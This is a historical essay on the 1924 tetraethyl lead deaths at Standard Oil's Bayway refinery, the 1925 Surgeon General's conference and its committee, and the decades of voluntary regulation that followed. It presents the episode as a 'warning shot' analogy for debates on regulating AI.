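# The 1924 Bayway tetraethyl lead deaths, the 1925 conference, and their use in arguments about AI regulation

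## Leaded gasoline and the deaths at Bayway, 1921 to 1924

Tetraethyl lead (TEL) is an oily liquid that refiners added to gasoline so that car engines could run harder without damage. In the last week of October 1924, five men who had been making it at Standard Oil of New Jersey's Bayway refinery, across the harbor from New York, became delirious and died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline within days. In May 1925 its maker, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General held a conference of scientists, companies and unions. A committee of experts then found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926 under voluntary industry safety rules, and leaded gasoline stayed on the American market for another half century.

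The episode is relevant to arguments about regulating artificial intelligence because a small, visible disaster came before a much larger and slower one. Some writers on AI risk hope that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would prompt governments to prevent a worse one. Bayway was an accident of that kind, and governments responded to it, but the worse harm still followed.

### Knock, and what lead did about it

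A gasoline engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, compresses the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work from the same fuel. But Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, told the 1925 conference that at high compression the fuel could burn sixty or seventy times faster than normal, which drivers heard as a knock (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). The heat went into the cylinder walls instead of pushing the piston, and hotter walls made the next stroke more likely to knock. Carmakers therefore kept compression low, and Kettering estimated that an ordinary car used about 5 percent of the energy in its gasoline. He thought a fuel that did not knock would let them raise efficiency by at least half.

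His laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried one additive after another. Iodine stopped knock at about 3 percent of the fuel and aniline at about 2 percent, but nobody could supply enough of either. On December 9, 1921, Thomas Midgley, the engineer who ran the search, found that TEL worked at roughly one part in 1,300. The historian William Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, gives the dose as 2 to 4 grams a gallon; Standard Oil spoke of three cubic centimeters. (That much TEL weighs about five grams, a little over three of them lead, so Kovarik's figure probably counts the metal alone.)

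The lead in gasoline burned to lead oxide, which fused onto the spark plugs. The laboratory prevented this by adding a bromine compound, which turned the lead into lead bromide. The lead bromide then left through the exhaust pipe and went into the street.

General Motors had commercial reasons to favor TEL. Treating a gallon of gasoline took a penny's worth, and the company could patent TEL but not ethyl alcohol, an antiknock that Midgley had praised to fellow engineers two months before his discovery. Whether alcohol or something else would have worked as well became a separate dispute in 1925. According to Jamie Lincoln Kitman's investigation for The Nation (2000), Midgley wrote to Kettering in March 1923 that they could count on a fifth of the country's gasoline at three cents gross a gallon. Kovarik puts that at about $36 million a year. Higher compression also suited the plans of Alfred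 Sloan, the company's new president, to beat Ford with faster and more powerful cars.

A filling station in Dayton sold the first leaded gasoline on February 1, 1923. By October 1924, about 17,000 gasoline pumps had a small hand pump that added the concentrated fluid at the station. General Motors and Standard Oil had by then formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the fluid.

### Two hazards

Two different dangers came with the product, and much of the later argument turned on which of them people had in mind.

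Concentrated TEL dissolves in fat, so it enters through the skin as well as the lungs, and it attacks the brain. A worker could fall ill within hours of heavy exposure, or after a few weeks on the job. This acute poisoning threatened the people who made, shipped or blended the pure liquid. W. A. Eldridge, testing TEL for the army's Chemical Warfare Service in 1924, killed dogs by applying 0.3 cubic centimeters per kilogram of body weight to their shaved skin. Smaller doses had a cumulative effect, and a small dog given a tenth of a cubic centimeter a day seemed well after ten days but died after the twenty-first dose.

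The public was exposed mostly to a dust of ordinary lead compounds from car exhaust, because gasoline contains very little TEL and the engine burns it. Lead in this form does harm slowly as it builds up in the body, and chronic poisoning from years of slight exposure is easy to mistake for other illnesses. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 systematic review, lists the effects as loss of IQ and attention disorders in children, and high blood pressure, kidney disease and stroke in adults. Garage and filling-station workers handled the fuel and also breathed more exhaust than most people, and the US Bureau of Mines treated their exposure as a separate hazard.

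### The warnings of 1922

The companies knew that TEL was poisonous before they sold any. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont, then president of General Motors, described it to his brother Irénée as "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin". The family's chemical company, DuPont, owned more than a third of General Motors and would soon make most of the TEL.

That October William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the Public Health Service, wrote to the assistant surgeon general, A. M. Stimson, that early production had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning and that lead oxide dust would probably hang low in the air on busy roads. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), the first detailed history of the dispute by public health historians, reports that Stimson wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have run them declined, saying that they might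 take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data. His reasoning is sound enough for a poison that disables people within a week, but ordinary use would reveal a poison that takes years to act only after it had harmed people.

In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to Pierre du Pont. He pointed out that lead poisoning often came from "the daily intake of minute quantities" and asked whether wide use of TEL in engines might be a decided health hazard. Midgley replied for the companies that they had given the question "very serious consideration", though "no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Midgley was ill with lead poisoning at the time. In January 1923 he cancelled his lectures, wrote that his lungs were affected, and left for Florida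 to recover.

He also received private warnings from Harvard, MIT and Yale, and from a chemist in Germany who had worked with TEL for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and perhaps the country's leading expert on exhaust gas, refused an offer to study TEL for General Motors because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

### Making TEL

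Men were dying of TEL well before Bayway. DuPont's plant at Deepwater, in southern New Jersey, lost its first worker in September 1923, and so many of the men there hallucinated insects that they called the building the House of the Butterflies. *Tetraethyl Lead Fatal to Makers* (The New York Times, 1925) listed three more deaths at Deepwater between July and October 20, 1924, including that of Sim Jones, a janitor who had absorbed the poison through his old shoes. Two men died in April 1924 at the General Motors plant in Dayton. Almost nobody outside the companies connected these cases. A local editor told the Times that DuPont suppressed news of the Deepwater plant and that his paper got what it printed from the workers.

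Plants at the time made TEL in batches. According to Kovarik, workers had to open the reaction vessels between stages, which released vapor, and they used shovels and their boots to squeeze half-molten lead through grates and recover the stirring parts. Standard Oil had found a faster, cheaper process that combined a lead alloy with ethyl chloride, and in August 1924 it began production in a makeshift plant at Bayway.

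The companies' own doctors gave the best description of that plant in the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925). Nearly all the machinery stood in one crowded room, and a foreman might call any man to any part of it. Workers filled the vessels with lead alloy from a platform ten feet above the floor, and the dust drifted down over everyone. Several times a vessel blew out, and the whole shift ran outside and stayed there until the smell had gone, sometimes for two or three hours. There were also spills, and the men did not always wear the protective equipment the doctors had recommended. Builders were still at work during production, so pipe fitters fell ill too, as did a man who had been mending a ventilator in the roof. Two others were poisoned by walking through the room to another job.

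Engineers from DuPont visited Bayway in September 1924 and judged the precautions "grossly inadequate". According to DuPont's internal history of 1936, Standard dismissed their suggestions. DuPont had some interest in blaming Standard, since its own workers had died at Deepwater, but the doctors' list of faults tends to support its account.

### The last week of October

The illness began with sleeplessness, bad dreams and loss of appetite. Blood pressure and temperature fell. In severe cases, patients became delusional and then violent, and hospital staff put several of the Bayway men in straitjackets. Morphine made them worse. Standard Oil already knew about these symptoms from its consulting physician, W. Gilman Thompson. On May 18, 1924, he had sent the company a report on two earlier victims whose illness followed the same course, including the hallucinations and the way they died.

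*The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994), a study of the newspaper coverage, dates the first Bayway death to Saturday, October 25, but Rosner and Markowitz date the deaths from October 26 to October 30. The companies' medical department shut the works on October 25. A county medical examiner alerted the prosecutor, and by Monday the story was on front pages.

Sources disagree about the toll. Rosner and Markowitz report that five of 49 workers died and 35 fell ill, together over 80 percent of the workforce. *Time*'s report "Tetraethyl Lead", from the week after the deaths, gives 45 men on three shifts, ten of whom escaped harm. The table lists the main counts for the three plants.

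| Source and date of count | Bayway | Deepwater | Dayton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, 1924 | 5 dead; 10 of 45 men unaffected | – | – |
| Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning, April 1925 | 71 poisoned, of whom 5 died | 6 dead | 2 dead, about 60 poisoned in all |
| The New York Times, June 1925 | – | 8 dead, 300 ill | – |
| Rosner and Markowitz, 1985 | 5 dead, 35 ill, of 49 | at least 4 dead, over 300 poisoned | at least 2 dead |
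| Kovarik, 2005 | 7 dead and 33 hospitalized in the introduction; 5 dead later in the article | 10 dead | at least 2 dead, 40 hospitalized |

The count of five deaths at Bayway is almost certainly right. The companies' doctors could account for each one, four in one New York hospital and one in Elizabeth, the town next to the refinery. Kovarik's earlier paper gives at least 17 deaths at all three plants, and his later figures add up to 17 only if five of the deaths were at Bayway. At the 1925 conference, Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labor research group, spoke of 11 dead and 149 poisoned, but the Times had not yet published its findings on Deepwater. She complained that no government agency had compiled a list.

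### What the companies said, and what the cities did

Standard Oil initially handled its public response badly. A manager at the plant told reporters, "These men probably went insane because they worked too hard." Thompson said that he knew nothing of what had happened and that it was in the public interest to say nothing. He had written the May report, and he chaired the committee that the three companies had set up that summer to investigate the earlier deaths. The father of one dead man said that the plant's doctors had told his son the work would not hurt him.

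On October 30 the company held a press conference at its New York headquarters. In a written statement, it described "unforeseen accidents" and a sudden escape of fumes, and said that more than 10,000 filling stations had sold the diluted product for over a year with no reported ill effects. Then Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands, dried them with a handkerchief, and held a bottle of it under his nose for more than a minute. He said he would take no risk by doing so every day, and he blamed the injuries on workers who had ignored instructions. Under questioning he admitted the two deaths at Dayton.

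Less than a year earlier, Midgley had told the American Chemical Society that dipping a finger in TEL caused insomnia and loss of appetite, so Kovarik suspects that the liquid in the demonstration was glycerine. The demonstration was also hard to reconcile with the company's statement, since a single sudden escape could hardly have killed five men if a minute of fumes was harmless. Doctors at the hospital told the Herald Tribune that lead had built up in the men gradually.

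The Union County prosecutor said he was convinced that many of the workers had not known the danger, and New Jersey's labor commissioner said that nobody had told him of it. In early November, the state ordered the works to stay shut. A grand jury sat until February 1925 and brought no charges, although it found that poisoning had caused the deaths and recommended safer machinery before Standard resumed operations. The Ethyl Corporation stopped using the 17,000 hand pumps and had the fluid blended into gasoline in bulk before delivery to filling stations, which removed a danger to station attendants but did not address exhaust.

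New York City's Board of Health banned leaded gasoline on the day of Midgley's demonstration. Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and New Jersey followed within days, and New York State also imposed a ban. The city's board cited the danger to the community, particularly from exhaust. This reasoning was a weak point in the bans, because the deaths had shown that concentrated TEL kills the people who make it but were not evidence about exhaust. A company that made its factories safe could therefore say that it had dealt with the problem.

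Henderson had briefly added to the confusion by telling newspapers in the first days that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in passers-by. He said this because General Motors had told him in 1922 that cars would carry undiluted TEL in a second tank. He corrected himself within days. He then warned of slow lead poisoning from dust, about a ton of it a day on Fifth Avenue if every car used the fuel. Thirty years later, a General Motors lawyer was still complaining that the press had presented a manufacturing hazard as a public one.

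Ohio, where sales had started, did not act. Emery Hayhurst of the state health department said he had no evidence of danger to the public. Rosner and Markowitz found from his letters that he was consulting for the Ethyl Corporation at the time, while also advising the Workers' Health Bureau and secretly passing its criticisms to the government. He wrote the unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the fuel's "complete safety".

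### The Bureau of Mines study

The industry did have one piece of research on exhaust. General Motors had realized that nobody would trust a study of its own, so in September 1923, seven months after sales began, it agreed to pay the Bureau of Mines to do one. The contract became tighter each time the parties revised it:

- In September 1923 the Bureau promised to issue no press or progress reports while the work went on, since General Motors feared "scare headlines". It kept a fairly free hand over its final conclusions.
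- In June 1924 it agreed to submit every manuscript to the company for "comment and criticism".
- In August 1924 the new Ethyl Corporation asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and got it. A private company now had a veto over the publication of federal research.

The Bureau's staff used the trade name Ethyl in their letters and left out the word "lead" in case a letter reached the newspapers. But in July 1924 a General Motors research director wrote to the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

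Over about eight months, the Bureau's scientists put monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons in a chamber 188 times, for three or six hours at a time, and exposed them to diluted exhaust from an engine running on leaded gasoline. The animals grew normally, showed no signs of lead poisoning, and had no detectable lead stored in their bodies. Only about 28 percent of the lead that could in theory have reached the air was floating in it. The rest had stuck in the engine and exhaust pipe or come out in pieces too large to float. The Bureau released these findings on October 31, 1924, the day after the fifth death, and the New York Times ran them under the headline "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas".

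Cecil Drinker, who taught public health at Harvard and edited the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, told the Bureau in January that its report was "inadequate" as a public health investigation. The fullest critique of the method is in a letter by Henderson (1925) to Burnham. Henderson was willing to grant that every chemical analysis was correct, but he objected that the chamber's fans moved so much air that dust could not settle, whereas in a garage it builds up from month to month. The exhaust was also more dilute than in many real garages, where inspectors often found far more carbon monoxide than the Bureau's dilution allowed for, and so presumably more lead. As a better test, he proposed running exhaust through the empty chamber for several weeks, shutting it off, and then making the animals live in the dust. He also noted that the companies were reportedly looking for an additive that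 would blow all of the lead out of the exhaust pipe, which would make the reassuring 28 percent figure obsolete.

The companies' doctors replied that the critics had neither visited the laboratory nor repeated the experiments. This did not address Henderson's objection, which was to the design of the experiments.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead in industry, was equally concerned about who had paid for the investigation. In a letter to Cumming on February 12, 1925, which survives in the same file as Henderson's, she warned that workers would always doubt a negative result because General Motors had funded the work. They also knew that the company had gone to market before the findings were in. She wanted a public body "beyond suspicion" to conduct a new investigation, and proposed the Public Health Service.

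On January 30, New York State's Public Health Council adopted a rule that allowed deliveries of concentrated TEL to refineries and filling stations. Hamilton attributed the rule to the Bureau's report, and Henderson told Cumming that the rule virtually authorized sale to the public. New York City kept its own ban for the time being. Cumming replied that he wanted to take action, but thought it somewhat discourteous to do so before the Bureau had finished its experiments. At the end of April he called the conference for May 20.

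## The Surgeon General's conference and its committee, 1925 to January 1926

### When sales stopped

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales on May 5, 1925, fifteen days before the conference met. Rosner and Markowitz place the suspension at the end of the conference, but the proceedings that the US Public Health Service published that August rule this out. Ethyl's sales manager told the conference the date and said that total sales had reached about 300 million gallons by then. DuPont's representative said that his plant had shut early in the month at Ethyl's request.

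The reason for the suspension is less certain. E. W. Webb of Ethyl told the conference that the board had acted "without any pressure whatsoever" after learning that prominent scientists disagreed about the hazard. According to the US Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), written when the industry wanted to put more lead in gasoline, the company stopped at the Surgeon General's suggestion. Both accounts could be true, since Cumming could suggest a suspension but had no power to order one. Either way, the companies had done what their critics wanted before the conference began, and they could end the suspension whenever they liked.

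### A meeting without powers

Cumming opened the conference by saying that it was "in no sense a legal hearing". No federal law gave his Service jurisdiction over interstate shipments of a substance like TEL, even if it proved injurious. The Service could investigate and publish, but restrictions were up to the states and cities. He also could not pay the visiting professors' train fares. Henderson thought the lack of federal authority mattered more than TEL did. Federal law covered food but not gasoline, and he handed Cumming a resolution asking Congress to let some agency investigate and advise on other substances in interstate commerce. The conference never voted on the resolution.

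Kettering made the industry's economic case, saying that Americans would burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline that year and 15 billion the next, so they needed more efficient engines, much smaller ones, or a better fuel. Frank Howard of Standard Oil, who spoke for all three companies near the end of the day, called TEL an "apparent gift of God" and said the companies could not in good conscience give it up over fears.

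Midgley, speaking about the factories, described TEL as "not so much a dangerous poison as it is a treacherous one", because its early symptoms did not resemble ordinary lead poisoning. He said that it became dangerous when men were careless and that discipline and better machinery had largely solved the problem. Harriet Silverman of the Workers' Health Bureau replied by reading from the New Jersey labor commissioner's report on Standard Oil's plant. According to the report, a cleaner had died because he failed to wash, and the company now took a day's pay from any man who did not bathe.

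Robert Kehoe, the physician who had monitored the Dayton workers' health since June 1924, gave figures that did not fit well with Midgley's account either. Even with new ventilation, automatic machinery and gas masks, 18 of about 100 men had shown symptoms since August. Kehoe presented this as progress, but David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, called it a high rate for any lead trade. Edsall still thought manufacturers could make TEL reasonably safely, and he was more worried about garages and exhaust.

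### The case against exhaust

Henderson estimated how much lead people would inhale on busy streets. He and a Yale colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York traffic, and because engines give off lead and carbon monoxide together, he could calculate the lead from the carbon monoxide. By his calculation, exhaust from leaded gasoline carried about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each liter of carbon monoxide. Busy streets had one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 parts of air. A man breathing four to five thousand liters of air in ten hours would therefore inhale about half a milligram of lead a day, if none of it stuck in the muffler. The toxicologist Kobert had estimated that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Henderson's figure for garage workers was two and a half milligrams, but garages had about ten times as much carbon monoxide as busy streets,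 so his method should have given five.

New animal experiments also showed that lead was absorbed. The Bureau of Mines had repeated its exhaust test with five times the normal dose of lead. The animals seemed healthy, but some animals of every species had stored lead, and the dust on the chamber floor was one-tenth lead after six months. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, whom the companies' medical committee had recruited, kept rats above evaporating leaded gasoline for 22 hours a day. After a week the rats had stored lead, and two people working on his experiments had absorbed some.

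Edsall concluded from this that there was a hazard and that only its size was still in question. He compared garage work to house painting. A factory owner can control a group of workers in one place, but painters work alone and ignore instructions, so governments were increasingly taking the lead out of paint. Hamilton said she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even in factories with conscientious employers. "How are you going to control the whole country?" she asked.

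The health officers were less sure. Henry Vaughan, who ran Detroit's health department and was president of the American Public Health Association, said he kept wavering. His staff had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fluid or the fuel at filling stations for an average of 11 months. Of these, 137 had spilled it on themselves, and 16 of those had noticed slight effects such as burning or blotches. Vaughan saw no grounds for a ban in this, but wanted physiologists to say whether harm might appear later. Hayhurst, still Ethyl's undisclosed consultant, reported no known illness from the fuel in 11 Ohio cities.

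Surveys like these would probably have caught an outbreak of acute poisoning. Burnham pointed out that they were of little use for detecting chronic poisoning, because workers could not diagnose themselves and most doctors did not know the signs.

### Who had to prove what

Howard wanted the companies to stop only if someone proved harm. Kehoe promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, Ethyl would withdraw the fuel "from that moment", but said that nobody should discard such a valuable material based on opinions. Joseph Aub, who studied lead poisoning at Harvard, wanted proof first that the fuel was harmless, since cars would scatter some 50,000 tons of lead a year if all American gasoline contained TEL. Burnham and the American Federation of Labor agreed with him, as did the director of the New York hospital that had treated the Bayway men.

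Haven Emerson, professor of public health at Columbia, said that officials could not justify acting until laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive, but that in future no possibly dangerous chemical should go on retail sale without proof "beyond doubt" that it was harmless. Products already on the market before such a rule would therefore have the benefit of the doubt that he wanted to deny to later ones.

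Neither side could have proved its case quickly, because chronic poisoning develops slowly and is easily missed. Henderson described hat makers in Danbury, Connecticut, whose hands shook so badly from mercury that they could not bring a glass of water to their mouths. Local doctors had not recognized the cause.

Speakers at the conference disagreed about whether healthy people normally have lead in their bodies. Kehoe had compared ten men exposed to leaded gasoline with ten unexposed men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said the fuel had never been on sale. The exposed men had 1.57 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of dried feces, and the unexposed men had 1.30. If everyone excreted lead, finding it in a garage worker would prove little. Aub replied that normal people had none, and Edsall said that Kehoe's results must contain a technical error.

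The critics' standard also had a practical difficulty. Francis Patterson, who had run industrial hygiene for the state of Pennsylvania, asked how a committee could study men at filling stations if nobody was selling the fuel. Henderson answered that the companies could supply some garages for a trial while public sales remained suspended. I think this would have been the best proposal of the day if it had allowed several years for the trial, because it would have produced evidence while exposing few people.

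### Whether lead had a substitute

Hamilton told the conference that she was "utterly unwilling" to believe that only TEL could stop knock. She said that Britain had been desperate for fighter planes in 1917, but after 12 deaths it still gave up a poisonous solvent used in coating them, because its chemists had found a replacement. Henderson reported that Yale chemists thought other antiknocks were possible.

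Kettering's own testimony partly supported them. He said that alcohols and aromatic compounds allowed high compression without knock. His laboratory had rated its additives against gasoline containing 40 percent benzol, a crude form of benzene. Howard added that benzol blends had made up 70 percent of the motor gasoline sold in Baltimore in 1923. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that General Motors chose lead over "other viable alternatives". Historians who held the older view saw the discovery of TEL as a vital turning point for high-compression engines and generally accepted that the engines needed lead.

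Kovarik is right that General Motors knew of fuels that worked, but supplying enough of them was the harder problem. Blending 40 percent benzol into all the gasoline of 1925 would have taken almost 5 billion gallons of benzol, which was largely a by-product of making coke. TEL had the same effect in a tiny dose. Benzol was also poisonous. Howard said that it caused a dangerous anemia, and high concentrations had killed many of the Bureau of Mines' guinea pigs. Alcohol was safer, and farms could supply the raw material, but it too had to make up a large share of the fuel.

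Lead was therefore the cheapest known way to achieve high compression in large cars, but that did not make it indispensable. Smaller engines would also have saved gasoline, though Kettering mentioned them only as a sacrifice. Nobody at the conference compared these options, and the committee's instructions did not include them.

### The resolution

Late in the afternoon Emerson and Matthias Nicoll, New York State's health commissioner, proposed that Cumming appoint a committee, and "that until such time distribution of this substance be discontinued". Patterson moved to strike the second part. Howard said the companies were inclined to agree about stopping, but objected "most strenuously to this conference taking such action". Webb complained of an implied threat, and Vaughan pointed out that distribution had already stopped, so it could not be discontinued. Everyone then accepted new wording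 from Emerson, in which the conference "indorses as wise" Ethyl's decision to suspend sales temporarily. The new wording praised the company for stopping but dropped the request, which would have had no legal force, that it wait for the committee's report.

The rest of the resolution called for seven recognized authorities in clinical medicine, physiology and industrial hygiene to report by January 1, if possible, on the health hazards of the sale and general use of leaded gasoline. Burnham added that only public funds should pay for the investigation, and that the Service should bring the results back to a public conference with labor represented. Cumming asked for objections and heard none.

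The Service's Office of Industrial Hygiene and Sanitation ran the investigation, so public money probably paid for it. The public conference with labor apparently never took place. The US Public Health Service's 1959 report quotes the promise in full, but the only later meeting it describes is of state and territorial health officers, who approved draft regulations on May 25, 1926. It notes that Kehoe attended the Service's 1926 conference on TEL, and mentions nobody from a union.

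### The study of 252 men

William Howell, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins, chaired the committee. Its members included Edsall and the Harvard pharmacologist Reid Hunt. Henderson and Hamilton were not members, and neither was anyone from the companies or the unions. The committee first met in June 1925 and put J. P. Leake of the Public Health Service in charge of the investigation on June 29. The committee considered his full report on December 22 and signed its own on January 17, 1926. Leake therefore had less than six of the committee's seven months to plan the study, examine the men and write up the results.

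His team examined 252 men in five groups:

| Men | Work | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Drivers | Ordinary gasoline |
| 77 | Drivers | Leaded gasoline |
| 21 | Garage and filling-station workers | Ordinary gasoline |
| 57 | Garage and filling-station workers | Leaded gasoline |
| 61 | Workers in two industrial plants | Heavy lead dust |

The last group showed the effects of serious exposure. Doctors examined the men for symptoms, measured the lead in their feces, and looked for stippled red blood cells, whose dark specks can be an early sign of lead absorption. The team also sampled air and dust.

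Drivers who used leaded gasoline showed no definite signs of absorbing lead after about two years. Garage workers who handled it had no symptoms of poisoning. They had somewhat more lead and stippling than garage workers who did not handle it, but much less than the men in the dusty plants.

These results could not rule out slow accumulation. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for only 27 months before the suspension, so nobody outside the laboratories could have used it for longer, and the team did not follow the men in later years. Lead in the feces was also an imperfect measure of how much the body had stored. Aub had warned the conference that it might not have been absorbed, and that nearly all stored lead is in the bones. Edsall had said that people could carry lead for a long time without symptoms or excretion, until something like a change of diet released it.

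The groups were also small. Even if none of the 134 men exposed to leaded gasoline was ill, the true rate of illness could have been as high as about 2 percent. Burnham had counted some 767,000 drivers, garage hands and station workers in the country, and 2 percent of them would be more than 15,000 people. The study included no children. The drivers who burned ordinary gasoline shared the roads with cars that burned Ethyl, so any lead that both groups of drivers breathed from other people's exhaust would not have shown up as a difference between them.

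Hunt estimated street exposure separately, on the premise that most of the lead stayed in the engine. The Bureau of Mines' figure of 28 percent gave this some support, but not all of the remainder had stayed in the car, and deposits do not stay there forever. A car burning 500 gallons a year would take in about 1.5 kilograms of lead, so if 70 percent stayed behind, the engine and muffler would gain about a kilogram every year. The premise also made a large difference to the estimate, since counting only 28 percent of the lead would cut Henderson's daily street dose from half of Kobert's danger level to about a seventh.

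### The verdict

*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that the fuel kept to the specified composition, which allowed about three cubic centimeters of TEL a gallon, and that "proper regulations" controlled its distribution and use. The limit on lead came from commercial practice at the time and had no basis in health, as the US Public Health Service acknowledged in 1959.

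The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time, and blamed the deadline. It warned that if leaded gasoline became widespread, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us". The 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline sold before the suspension were less than 3 percent of the gasoline Kettering expected Americans to burn in 1925 alone. The committee added that longer experience might show that even the "slight storage of lead" in the men it studied led to poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It therefore said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and asked for an appropriation to continue it under the Surgeon General.

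Much of this caution did not reach the public. In September, *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926), a sarcastic article in the communist Daily Worker, summed up the official message as "They had an investigation and now everything is sitting pretty."

The committee's verdict was reasonable as a finding about illness up to 1925. The committee knew of no serious poisoning outside the manufacture and blending of concentrated TEL, and it reported the stored lead it found. The verdict is harder to defend as advice on what to do next. The conference had asked for a statement of the hazards, but the committee also said that they did not justify a ban. That conclusion follows from the evidence only if people who want a ban must prove harm, and the conference had failed to settle whether they must.

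In May, Edsall had said that only prolonged study could show it was safe to continue, but in January he signed a report that asked for prolonged study and let sales continue in the meantime. The committee could have recommended selling the fuel in only a few cities and following drivers, garage workers and children there for several years. Neither the committee nor Cumming could have enforced such a plan, but Ethyl had publicly promised to respect evidence of a hazard and would have found it awkward to refuse. The committee instead adopted a plan under which states would adjust their rules as new findings came in, although nobody had yet funded the research.

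## Voluntary rules and the spread of leaded gasoline, 1926 to 1996

### Rules that no state adopted

The US Public Health Service meant the safety rules that state health officers approved in May 1926 to become state law. Ethyl's president then promised to make and sell TEL in keeping with the rules' intent. The Service wrote in 1959 that this promise had apparently removed the pressure for state regulation. No state adopted the rules, and the country still had no state or federal law on the health aspects of TEL at that time. Many foreign governments accepted the American rules as understandings, but only Venezuela passed a law.

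The rules had four parts:

- Factories had to teach every worker about the hazard, ventilate the machinery separately from the room, and check workers' blood for stippling. Anyone whose results changed markedly had to leave TEL work, whether or not lead was the cause.
- Distributors could mix the fluid into gasoline only in bulk, at main distribution centers. They had to keep to the committee's limit of about three cubic centimeters (cc) a gallon.
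- Filling stations had to post a warning that the fuel was for engines and not for cleaning.
- Garages were to let in fresh air, wash or vacuum up dust, and put up a notice against running engines indoors for more than 30 seconds.

The rules dealt mainly with the danger that had killed the men at Bayway. None covered exhaust in the street or the total amount of lead that cars could burn. They do seem to have protected workers who handled TEL. In the summer of 1958 Henry Doyle of the Public Health Service visited Ethyl's plant at Baton Rouge, a Standard Oil mixing plant in Louisiana and DuPont's works at Deepwater, and found "very high hygienic standards". The Service knew of no lead poisoning from making, mixing or using TEL since the rules began. Doyle relied partly on interviews with company officials, and DuPont had kept its early deaths quiet for over a year, but a death toll like that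 of 1924 would have been hard to hide for three decades.

The exception was tank cleaning, which the rules did not mention. In 1928, men who cleaned tanks that had held leaded gasoline began to fall ill, and by 1940 about 15 had died, three times the toll at Bayway. Ethyl then put its field staff in charge of every tank cleaning in the country, and the poisonings nearly stopped. The company could fix a hazard without a law when men were visibly dying from it, but even then it took about 12 years.

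### From one million pounds to 510 million

Ethyl supplied the Public Health Service with these figures for American consumption. The totals include aviation fuel.

| Year | TEL, million pounds | Average in car gasoline, cc a gallon |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 1926 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 1930 | 14.5 | 0.25 |
| 1940 | 116.7 | 1.30 |
| 1950 | 312 | 2.00 |
| 1956 | 510 | 2.32 |

Consumption of tetraethyl lead (TEL) grew about 500-fold within 30 years of the committee's warning about widespread use. TEL is roughly 64 percent lead by weight, so the 451 million pounds used in car gasoline in 1956 contained about 145,000 tons of lead, compared with the 50,000 tons that Joseph Aub had worried about in 1925.

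The use of lead in gasoline peaked in the early 1970s. Kovarik puts the peak at about 200,000 tons a year, while the environmental chemist Jerome Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, puts it at more than 270,000. Nriagu also estimates that Americans burned over 6 million tons of lead in gasoline between 1926 and 1985.

### The Surgeon General's letters

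According to Kitman (2000), in *The Secret History of Lead*, Hugh Cumming never asked Congress for the research money that the committee wanted and instead vouched for the product. In 1928 he urged New York City's health officials to lift their ban, telling them there were "no good grounds" for it. The same year Ethyl's president, Earle Webb, told him that British scientists were worried about TEL. Cumming thanked Webb and contacted the British health ministry.

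In 1931 he cabled his office from Paris and ordered it to send the Swiss health minister favorable reports on Ethyl. Around 1934 he wrote letters introducing Webb to health officials abroad. In them he said that the Service had given the fuel a clean bill of health, which went well beyond the committee's verdict.

Kitman bases all this on letters and cables. He quotes some of them, but mostly doesn't name the archive that holds them. He also quotes a 1936 Federal Trade Commission order. The commission acted on a complaint from Ethyl and stopped competitors from disparaging leaded gasoline, which it called "entirely safe to the health of motorists and the public".

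Kitman's explanations are less convincing than the documents he cites. He suggests that Cumming's letters of introduction repaid the du Pont family for a donation to Franklin Roosevelt's 1932 campaign. But Cumming had been doing Ethyl similar favors since 1928, under Republican presidents, so the donation explains little. Kitman also implies that Cumming won over the British ministry. The ministry referred to American findings when it approved TEL, but it could have read them without his help. Kitman also wrongly says that Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant, was a member of the 1926 committee.

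The industry replies that Kitman prints concern the poorer countries still buying TEL in 2000 and do not address Cumming. A former spokesman for Octel, the British company that by then made most TEL, said that nobody had proved any harm to health and that there was no need to rush. An Ethyl vice president argued that countries without enough food, clean water or sewers should spend their money on those first. That is a fair point about priorities, but the World Bank had calculated that the United States saved more than $10 for every dollar it spent on switching to unleaded fuel.

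### Kehoe's threshold

Since no public money came, the companies took over the research. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that the committee had seen no immediate danger, so the studies should continue under the Public Health Service's supervision and "at the expense of the industry most concerned". General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl paid to found the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, and Kehoe ran it. Nriagu reports that the university contributed one dollar a year to his salary and the lead industry paid the rest.

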